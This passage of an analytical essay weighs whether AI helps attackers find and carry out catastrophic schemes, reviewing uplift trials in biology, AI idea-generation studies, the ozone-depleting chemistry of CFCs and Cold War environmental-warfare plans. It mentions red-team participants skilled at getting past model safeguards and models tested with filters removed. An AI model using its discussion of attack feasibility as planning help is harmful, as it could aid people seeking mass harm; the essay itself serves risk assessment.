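
Better screening gives a ninetyfold improvement without any new ideas. Starting from 100,000 ideas would still give about 0.9, because good and bad ideas would pass the screening in the same proportion as before. Making the tests a hundred times cheaper would help about as much as better screening, because the laboratory could then afford 1,000 of them.

More brainstorming helps a laboratory that has run out of ideas worth testing, or one that can pick out the very best candidates from a large pool by screening them. It is of little use to anyone who cannot tell a good idea from a bad one. A chatbot's ability to list a thousand ways to harm the world is therefore weak evidence for premise 3 unless the chatbot can also identify which would work.

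### How AI-generated ideas turn out

Two studies at Stanford University measured how good AI was at the first two stages, and then what happened when people tried the ideas out. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, to write one research proposal each. A system built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. All the proposals were converted to the same style, and 79 experts scored them without knowing which were AI-written. On a ten-point scale for novelty, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

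Most of the humans thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43 per cent of their past ideas, so the comparison was not with their best work. Still, the result suggests that a language model can produce proposals that specialists find original.

However, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the system generated for each topic were distinct, so further brainstorming soon produced mostly repeats. AI was also poor at screening ideas. When the team asked AI judges to separate the best-rated quarter of the ideas from the worst-rated quarter, the most accurate judge was right 53.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Human reviewers agreed with each other only 56.1 per cent of the time on a similar measure. Their overall scores closely followed how novel and exciting they found an idea, and had almost no correlation with how feasible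 they thought it was.

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first. They randomly assigned 24 of them an AI idea and 19 a human one, within each researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the work. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing which ideas came from AI.

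| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure and finished slightly behind. With so few projects, the final difference between the two groups is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. The AI scores fell further, though, and the difference in how far the two groups' scores fell is significant. Experts in the field had overrated the AI proposals.

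Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models are much more capable, so these scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. AI may have improved less at screening ideas than at writing them. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which AI reviews of papers focused on technical validity and gave too little weight to novelty, compared with expert reviews. A more durable finding is that experts could not reliably tell from a written proposal how a project would turn out, even in their own field and for projects that took about a hundred hours. This is also a reason for caution in judging an alarming scheme from a chatbot, particularly when the reader is a novice.

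### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

In mathematics, software can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. As SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so nobody has to trust the AI model that wrote it, although a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

The research organisation Epoch AI used Lean to measure how often AI makes real discoveries. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester maintains a catalogue of the many hundreds of problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 that remained open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five AI models each had one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours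 of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four solved none.

Epoch also gave Astra many more attempts, often with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five of the problems, and each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384. The whole effort cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved, because nearly all the money went on failed attempts. Astra failed all 172 attempts at the remaining problems.

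Generous and colleagues expect AI to make this sort of search affordable. They estimate that half a dozen specialists might cost a million dollars for each long-shot idea about how to break a code, whereas AI could generate and test a thousand candidate methods for a few hundred dollars. At those prices, even a very low success rate is acceptable. But the approach depends on the checker. Without Lean, Epoch would have had to read through many failed arguments by hand to find the few correct ones.

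Even in mathematics, checking a proof can take a lot of work. An OpenAI model had earlier resolved a famous Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

Astra's score of 3 per cent soon became a poor measure of what AI could do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) recorded that by 29 October 2026 people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them through OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Epoch had observed in September that AI companies disclosed little about how they obtained their most impressive results. Without the number of failed attempts, outsiders cannot tell whether a model solves most of the problems it tries or a tiny fraction. For premise 3, however, only the successes matter, and they show that AI can find things that able people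 have looked for and missed, at least where a machine can check the answer.

### The dispute over an enzyme

Biology is a harder test. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that most AI-enabled discoveries have been in areas where results can be checked relatively quickly, and that checking is more complex and expensive in the life sciences. In September 2026 the company nevertheless announced a discovery by its Claude model. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 AI agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for closer study. One agent noticed an unusual pattern of repeated DNA beside one of these genes, in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists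 turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic estimated that the search would have taken an expert weeks or months.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had not yet published their findings but had shared them with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system.

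Mestre accepts that he cannot show Anthropic took his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says he now finds it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin notes that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. He thinks AI is good at finding something rare in a large body of data when experts direct it, and less good at imaginative breakthroughs.

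Who deserves the credit would not matter to an attacker, but it matters here because premise 3 is about ideas that people have missed. If Anthropic's account is correct, its agents took a day to find what specialists had been studying for years, which is remarkable, but the specialists had not missed it. If Mestre's findings reached the model, it partly retrieved a known result. If the biologists guided the search closely, the case is better evidence that AI can help experts than that it can replace them. Outsiders cannot yet tell which of these explanations is right, in part because Anthropic did not publish its exact prompts.

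The dispute also shows how hard it is to establish that an idea is new. Another bioengineer said that many people in the field already knew about these enzymes, although nobody had described them in a journal. A harmful idea that is absent from the public literature might likewise be familiar to a few specialists or a government laboratory. An AI system that reached the same idea could still give its user information they didn't have, even though it wasn't the first to find it.

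The agents also did not complete all four stages. They generated and screened candidates, human scientists did the laboratory experiments, and nobody yet knows what the enzymes do. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told reporters that most of the work lies in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge". Abdullahi, in *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, similarly treats laboratory validation as what separates a convincing AI result from a viable discovery.

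### Schemes that nobody can rehearse

Biologists can test an enzyme in a dish, but nobody can run a full-scale test of a method for destroying atmospheric ozone or blacking out a country without carrying out the attack. Anyone planning such an attack in secret would have to rely on calculation, small experiments and guesswork.

Some parts of an attack on infrastructure are easier to test. An AI system that looks for software flaws can try each one on a copy of the program, which makes this kind of discovery more like mathematics. But a flaw in one program is far from enough to cause a national emergency. Whether a failure would spread, and how long it would last, depends on equipment, operators and repair crews that the copy does not include.

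Nuclear testing shows how badly expert calculations can go wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom compares this with an earlier calculation, made before the first nuclear test in 1945, which correctly found that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. He suggests that humanity was lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation instead. Errors of this kind will ruin many schemes, but they could also make one far more destructive than its planners intended.

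Better simulation would make some of this guesswork unnecessary. Generous and colleagues point to FourCastNet, an AI weather model whose developers report that it runs up to 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation. They estimate that better hardware alone would not have delivered such a gain until 2045. They also describe how accuracy in predicting the most complex protein structures rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. At that rate, biologists would have waited until the 2070s for the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold reached within a few years. Other fields could see similar jumps.

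Both systems, however, learned from decades of records, AlphaFold from protein structures and weather models from observed weather. No comparable records exist of ruined ozone layers or of national power systems collapsing in many different ways. A model that has learned how the atmosphere normally behaves will forecast conditions that have never occurred just as quickly, but nobody will know how far to trust the forecast. Volcanic eruptions and accidental blackouts provide a few tests, and models based on physical laws can extend somewhat beyond past experience. A realistic simulation of a power network also needs detailed information about that particular network, which its operator has good reason to keep private.

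Simulation is therefore likely to improve screening much sooner than it replaces testing. Better screening could still make a large difference, since in the glue example it alone raised the expected number of successes ninetyfold. It would help most with systems scientists already understand well, and it would help defenders too.

An attacker might also need less certainty than a scientist. A fanatic might go ahead with a scheme that had only a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe. This weakens the argument that untestable schemes are safe to ignore. Still, each attempt takes money and time and may attract police attention, so a group could not work through a long list of bad ideas. A state could make more attempts, but it would also have more to lose if an untested scheme failed publicly or harmed its own population.

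### Toxic molecules and mirror life

In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, described an experiment in which they took software that normally helps chemists avoid toxic compounds and had it look for toxic ones instead. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. Some matched known chemical weapons that were absent from its training data, which suggests that its predictions were better than random.

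The researchers generated the molecules and did a first round of screening by computer, but they did not make or test any of them. The experiment therefore does not establish how many of the 40,000 were as dangerous as the software predicted, how many a chemist could make, or whether any would be more useful to an attacker than existing chemical weapons. For a group like Aum, which already knew of a suitable poison and struggled to use it effectively, 40,000 more candidates would have been little help. A state with laboratories to test them might have found the list more valuable. The number of molecules is a poor measure of the danger, though the experiment is a fair warning about how quickly someone can turn a beneficial tool to harmful ends.

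Mirror life is better evidence that serious dangers can remain unrecognised. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and almost all life uses the same forms. Biologists had long discussed making a "mirror" organism from the opposite forms, mostly out of scientific interest. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade many of the natural defences of people, animals and plants, and could cause harm on an unprecedented scale. Some of them had previously worked towards creating mirror life. The group recommended that nobody build it unless there was strong evidence that it would be safe.

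This supports the claim in premise 3 that undiscovered dangers exist, since an idea had been public for years before specialists recognised how dangerous it might be. It does not support the claim about AI, because human experts did the reasoning. Mirror bacteria are also not an example of easy nukes, since the scientists thought that the ability to create them was probably at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. The danger is still a prediction, and nobody can safely test it in full.

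The delay gave the scientists time to publish their reasons, invite criticism and ask funders to stop supporting the work before anyone could misuse it. In Bostrom's story, Szilard has no such delay because his bomb needs only glass, metal and a battery. A warning detailed enough to convince other physicists would also tell them how to build one.

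## How much AI helps people carry out a plan

The Nth Country physicists produced a plausible bomb design but were still far from having a bomb. Premise 4 is that AI can help people carry out a plan, not only think of one. Researchers have tested this premise more directly than the others, mostly in biology. They have found that AI greatly improves beginners' answers to written questions, but have not yet shown that it enables beginners to finish difficult physical work.

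### Measuring uplift

Measuring uplift requires comparing people who have AI with people who don't, so questioning a chatbot alone is not enough. The standard method is a randomised trial, like those used to test medicines. Researchers recruit people of similar skill and randomly assign them to two groups, one that may use AI and the internet and one that may use only the internet. Both groups attempt the same safe task, which resembles part of the dangerous work. The researchers decide in advance what will count as success, so that they cannot choose a flattering measure after seeing the results. Ideally, the people who judge the work do not know who had AI.

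Because the details of a trial can change its result, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for settling them beforehand. The team, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, applied the rules to a model before its release. Non-experts planned imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In biology, non-experts had passed at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the subject. One group planned without AI on the first day and revised its plans with AI on the second, while other participants worked only with AI or only without it. This let the team measure how much AI helped people write a plan separately from how much it helped them improve one.

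Expert graders sometimes rated the instructions in AI-assisted plans as highly as an expert's own. But the improvement over public tools met the team's criteria only for radiological weapons. A model can evidently write instructions that experts rate highly without making its users' plans reliably better than a search engine would.

### Answers, plans and finished work

Many of the most alarming reports about AI and weapons concern the answers chatbots give. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises interviews in which biosecurity experts described detailed advice they had received while testing chatbots. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that one chatbot "was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world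 harm.

Relman's experience weakens the companies' reply a little, because public information is of limited use to people who don't know what to look for. But Relman is an expert and could recognise good advice, so his test cannot show what a beginner would have done with the same answers, or how far they would have got without them.

Tests give a more systematic picture. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading virologists averaged 22 per cent on portions of it, beginners using AI scored 28 per cent, and recent models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times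 as accurate as those with only the internet. AI alone often did better than the beginners using it, so they were not getting the best out of it.

An attack takes more than correct answers. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that if a project has seven steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is below 1 per cent. Olvera concludes that help with some of the steps leaves the overall odds extremely low. This is true, but the relative change can still be large. If AI raised the chance of success in three of the seven steps to 90 per cent, the overall chance would become

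0.9³ × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent before. The attackers would still probably fail, but a country that faced many such attempts would have good reason to worry about a nearly sixfold increase.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that attackers get one try at each. Attackers who can retry a failed step will have a better chance of success. But if one step is almost impossible for them, such as obtaining a scarce material, their overall chance stays close to zero however much AI helps with the other steps.

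### RAND's test of attack planning

The best-known early trial covered only the planning stage. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial in which twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. The teams worked on four scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. Every team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

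Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 to 9. RAND combined the biological and operational scores by taking their geometric mean, which gives an unbalanced plan a lower score than the ordinary average would. This is sensible, because a plan with unworkable biology would fail even if its logistics were excellent. A plan that scored 9 for its operations and 1 for its biology would get √(9 × 1) = 3 instead of 5.

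Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52 and teams with AI averaged 3.30. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64 per cent of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to form the basis of an effective attack.

RAND's trial compared four teams with eight, so it could have missed a modest effect. Differences between the teams also seem to have mattered more than access to AI. An extra team that was skilled at getting past a model's safeguards received the highest score, but Mouton and colleagues attributed this mainly to its diligent reading of academic papers. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or AI scored among the worst, even though they had AI. One of the models refused to answer many detailed questions, so the trial was partly a test of its safeguards.

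Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND may have overstated its result by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack, since it had tested only the ability to write a plan. The study also used models from the summer of 2023, so its null result is no evidence about current systems. The study is now useful mostly as an early example of the method.

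### A trial in a real laboratory

Researchers can find out whether AI helps with physical work only by having people do that work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Amodei disagree about whether conversation with an AI system can replace a skilled colleague. A trial in the summer of 2025 came closer than any historical case to testing this. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet.

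The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that is not known to cause disease. They had a fully equipped laboratory but received no training beyond the safety rules, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that usually block dangerous requests.

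The team's main measure, registered beforehand, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). So few people succeeded that the difference is almost no evidence that either group did better.

The AI group did better in other respects, with higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, the easiest core task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. AI users also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

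Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. They estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies in that range.

The interval is wide. If 20 per cent of beginners would complete a task with only the internet, AI would reduce this to 15 per cent at the bottom of the interval, but raise it to 28 per cent at the central estimate and 52 per cent at the top. The trial therefore cannot rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate, though it is evidence against a fivefold or tenfold increase. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial had ended, when they knew that few people had finished, so the result deserves less confidence than one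 from a measure fixed in advance.

The trial was too small because its designers had expected many more successes. They had assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Outside forecasters also overestimated success, though by less. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 60 forecasters and biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The forecasts were 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it.

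In the internet group, five complete beginners finished the core tasks with no AI and no teacher, and more than half of the group learned to grow cells, which biologists had thought was hard to acquire as a skill without a mentor. This suggests some laboratory skills are easier to pick up than the history of weapons programmes implies. But the beginners did not have to buy equipment, find a site or hide from anybody, and their tasks were simpler than a real project.

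### Why the chatbots did not help more

Tacit knowledge is part of the explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

The models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. According to Homeland Security Newswire, they found that incorrect advice was frequent, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

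More accurate chatbots should help beginners if they failed because the chatbot was wrong, but will not help them much if they failed because they lacked hands-on practice. The trial supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that untrained users cannot tell when instructions are mistaken, but this matters less as mistakes become rarer. Amodei's prediction could therefore be right about later models even if it is wrong about those of 2025.

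### Stronger models and more skilled users

Laboratory evidence lags behind the technology. A co-author of the trial, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year, and that AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. Companies usually have a few weeks at most between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it, so they rely on quicker tests.

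In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping people create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's judgement about its own product. A laboratory trial with beginners cannot test it, because people with ample resources have already overcome many of the material barriers, and knowledge may be a larger share of what they still lack.

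Skilled users may also get more from the same model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology could benefit more than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. The most direct evidence on novel routes would come from trials with teams of experts working on novel weapons. METR's author thinks these trials are essential but will be much harder to run. Experts are hard to recruit, success is hard to define when nobody knows the right answer, and the research itself could be dangerous.

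Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer trial in which beginners had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Some used Reflection's new model, Beam, and others used a competing model, Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model materially helped beginners. The trial's basic weakness is that both groups had AI, so it can show only whether one model helped more than the other. It also had few participants, one of whom was a significant outlier, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. These trials should be more informative.

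### Attackers who used chatbots

People planning attacks have already used AI. In January 2025 an American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while preparing, and OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful acts. That May, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives, and they accused another man of supplying him with chemicals.

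To show that AI changed the outcome of such an attack, investigators would need evidence that the attacker had failed without it, or had relied on advice he could not have found or understood himself. Public accounts of these two bombings contain no such evidence. As far as outsiders can tell, the attackers used AI as a search engine, and in Palm Springs an accomplice allegedly supplied chemicals for the bomb, which a chatbot could not have done.

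A better search engine could still make some difference. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio says there is a "stark qualitative difference" between getting a complete answer and trying to assemble the pieces alone. If complete answers keep some would-be attackers from giving up, court records will hardly show it, because the police can't tell from an attacker's chatbot logs what he would have done without the chatbot. Both bombings also caused only local damage, so they are poor evidence about catastrophic attacks.

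### What carries over to other kinds of attack

Nearly all of this evidence comes from biology. Its lessons about method apply to other fields: an alarming answer is weak evidence of uplift, a plan is weaker evidence than a finished task, and a trial without an ordinary comparison group cannot measure uplift. Plausible mistakes can also mislead users of any complicated technology. The estimate of 1.42 applies only to beginners in a well-stocked biology laboratory.

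Bajema and Zarka (2025) used a survey and a workshop of experts to study weapons of mass destruction. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, they argue that AI can directly affect only the parts of the work that people have turned into data or automated with machines. It can summarise research, translate documents, write software, run calculations, compare suppliers and keep a project on schedule. Somebody must still obtain the materials and equipment, find a place to work, operate the machinery and avoid attracting attention.

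Cyberattacks on infrastructure involve a lot of digital work, so the large gains on computer-based biology tasks may be a better guide to them than the laboratory trial. But in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found mostly insignificant uplift from 2025 models when 157 people attempted complete attacks on test systems. People attacking the same infrastructure physically would still face many of the practical problems that arise in a laboratory.

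Biologists have good reason to ask whether a single beginner can complete a delicate procedure, because germs reproduce and one success could do widespread harm. Any known method of attacking the atmosphere would require industrial production and transport, which better instructions would do little to provide.

Trials with chatbots also test AI mainly as an adviser, so beginners' results are weak evidence of whether AI agents could replace some of a large project's staff. For now, agents would mostly replace desk workers. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has independently obtained biological materials for a weapons project or carried out unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous germ. An organisation could pay people to do the physical work under an AI system's direction, but it would need money and staff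 who either shared its aims or did not notice them.

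## Deliberate damage to the ozone layer and the climate

Money and staff would be the main obstacles for anyone trying to damage the atmosphere deliberately. Such damage is physically possible, because industry has already thinned the ozone layer and is warming the climate, but it did both by accident, through the ordinary business of many countries over several decades. Could a much smaller group do something similar on purpose, and would AI make it much easier?

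### How chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of the usual two. Sunlight creates it high in the atmosphere by splitting ordinary oxygen molecules into single atoms, which then join other oxygen molecules. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up. At ground-level pressure and temperature, all the ozone overhead would form a layer only about three millimetres thick, yet it shields the ground from ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer and damage crops, as Associated Press (2018) explains.

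Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Chemists developed them as refrigerants in the late 1920s because they neither burned nor poisoned people, and manufacturers later put them into spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids. Their stability made them safe in a kitchen but dangerous to the ozone layer. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so over several years they drift up into the stratosphere. There, intense ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms, which react with ozone in a cycle:

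Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second releases the chlorine atom, which can then destroy another ozone molecule. A single chlorine atom may do this thousands of times before some other reaction removes it.

This cycle multiplies the effect of a small amount of chlorine, as a small group would need, which makes the ozone layer a more plausible target than the atmosphere as a whole. The history of CFCs is a useful guide to scale because it shows how much industry it took to do serious damage even with this multiplying effect.

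### What a worldwide industry did in sixty years

Companies had sold CFCs for over forty years before anyone recognised the danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases would destroy ozone. The following February the chemical company Du Pont, reputedly the largest manufacturer by far, promised to stop making any fluorocarbon that "creditable scientific data" showed to be a threat to health, according to *Biospheric stability and the stratosphere*, an article from the time. The United States soon banned most CFC spray cans, but other uses grew. By the late 1980s, the world was producing more than a million tonnes of CFCs a year.

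In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. The loss is worst there because extreme cold allows clouds to form in the stratosphere, and reactions on the surfaces of those clouds turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone. The "ozone hole" is therefore largest in September or October, at the end of the southern winter, and warmer conditions seem to have made it smaller than usual in 2016 and 2017 (EarthSky (2018)). In the worst years, more than half the ozone above Antarctica disappeared in spring. The global average loss peaked at about 5 per cent in the early 1990s, and a large volcanic eruption in 1991 caused part of that.

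About sixty years of worldwide industrial production of ozone-depleting chemicals thinned the global ozone layer by roughly 5% and opened a seasonal hole over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives. This was a serious environmental problem but well short of a global catastrophe.

Ozone loss could have become a catastrophe. In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which at first only limited CFC production. They later strengthened it to require an end to production, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 everywhere. In 2009 a team led by NASA scientists simulated a world without the treaty, in which production kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. If the simulation is roughly right, catastrophic ozone loss is physically possible, but a growing global industry would have needed more than a century from the invention of CFCs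 to cause it.

The treaty has worked, though slowly. According to a 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Natural processes remove about 2 per cent of the CFC-11, one of the most common types, from the air each year, according to the Associated Press. At that rate, about half of any release is still there 34 years later.

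Sales of refrigerators and hairspray paid for building the factories, transporting the gases and releasing them into the air. An attacker who wanted only the damage would have to pay for all this themselves. They also could not use CFCs against an enemy without harming themselves and everyone else, because winds spread the gases around the whole planet. Most emissions came from the northern hemisphere, but the greatest ozone loss was over the South Pole.

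### Cold War plans for environmental warfare

Military planners were interested in environmental attack long before anyone knew that CFCs were harmful. In 1945 the biologist Julian Huxley told an audience of 20,000 at Madison Square Garden that nuclear weapons might be useful for "landscaping the Earth", or perhaps for changing the climate by melting the polar ice cap. In *Will Geoengineering Bring Security and Peace?*, the historian Fleming gives this as an early example of a long tradition of ambitious ideas about controlling the climate.

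Jacob Darwin Hamblin's book *Arming Mother Nature* (2013) is a history of the military side of that tradition. In 1960 a huge earthquake struck Chile, killing thousands of people and flooding hundreds of miles of coast. Planners at NATO, the Western military alliance, saw a possible weapon in the disaster, though most commentators saw a reminder of human helplessness. Hamblin writes in The Conversation's *The strange military origins of environmentalism* that the planners considered using hydrogen bombs to set off earthquakes and tsunamis, divert hurricanes or melt polar ice. They also imagined burning vast areas of vegetation to change local climates. NATO called these ideas "environmental warfare".

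According to an extract from Hamblin's book in Daily Kos' *Open thread for night owls*, the planners wanted hydrogen bombs because their advisers thought nothing else could match the power of nature. This limited the idea to countries that already had hydrogen bombs, for which an earthquake that might not happen was a poor substitute for dropping the bomb directly. Distillations' *A Vulnerable Earth*, a review of the book, notes that environmental weapons never replaced nuclear weapons in plans for a third world war.

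The research did greatly improve understanding of the planet. The American armed forces and other agencies paid for measurements of the air, oceans and ground all over the world to detect enemy activity and learn how the Earth might respond to nuclear war. These included Charles Keeling's record of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which became some of the best-known evidence of human influence on the atmosphere. Sixty years later, measurements from the same observatory helped to expose secret production of CFCs.

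### MacDonald's search for instabilities

*How To Wreck The Environment* (MacDonald, 1968) is a thoughtful early account of how environmental weapons might work, written as a warning by the American geophysicist Gordon MacDonald, a member of President Johnson's Science Advisory Committee. MacDonald began from the fact that people control very little energy compared with nature. An ordinary Atlantic hurricane may draw more energy from the sea than a thousand one-megaton bombs release, so brute force is unlikely to work. An attacker would instead need to find an instability, a place where nature has stored a lot of energy that a small push could release.

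This is essentially premise 3 applied to geophysics, the idea that cheap triggers for enormous effects exist and that somebody might find them. MacDonald discussed possible instabilities in weather, ice sheets, the Earth's crust and the oceans. He also wrote that a chemical or physical method of attacking ozone might one day open a temporary "hole" above a target area. He wrote this six years before Molina and Rowland's warning and seventeen years before anyone reported the Antarctic hole. He did not describe a working method, and he pointed out that sunlight replenishes ozone daily. Elsewhere in the essay he observed that material released in the upper atmosphere would soon disperse, so any military use would probably have global rather than local effects, which is a serious objection to a weapon meant to damage the ozone above one country.

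In 1956 Senator Estes Kefauver, then a candidate for vice-president, warned that a hydrogen bomb could tilt the Earth's axis by ten degrees. MacDonald and his colleague Walter Munk calculated that even a 100-megaton explosion would move the axis by less than a thousandth of a millimetre, because the bulge around the equator stabilises the planet. Physical laws are often enough to rule out a scheme without a test, but they are less help in confirming that one would work, because many more things have to go right.

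Fifty-eight years ago, MacDonald thought environmental modification would become practical because scientists understood the atmosphere better, satellites could observe it, and fast computers would let them test schemes in simulation. People now make similar claims about AI. MacDonald expected effective cloud modification within five to fifteen years and considered weapons that might arrive within ten to fifty. Others were bolder, such as President Eisenhower's weather adviser, who predicted in 1954 that within a decade forecasts would give the start and end of freezing rain to the minute.

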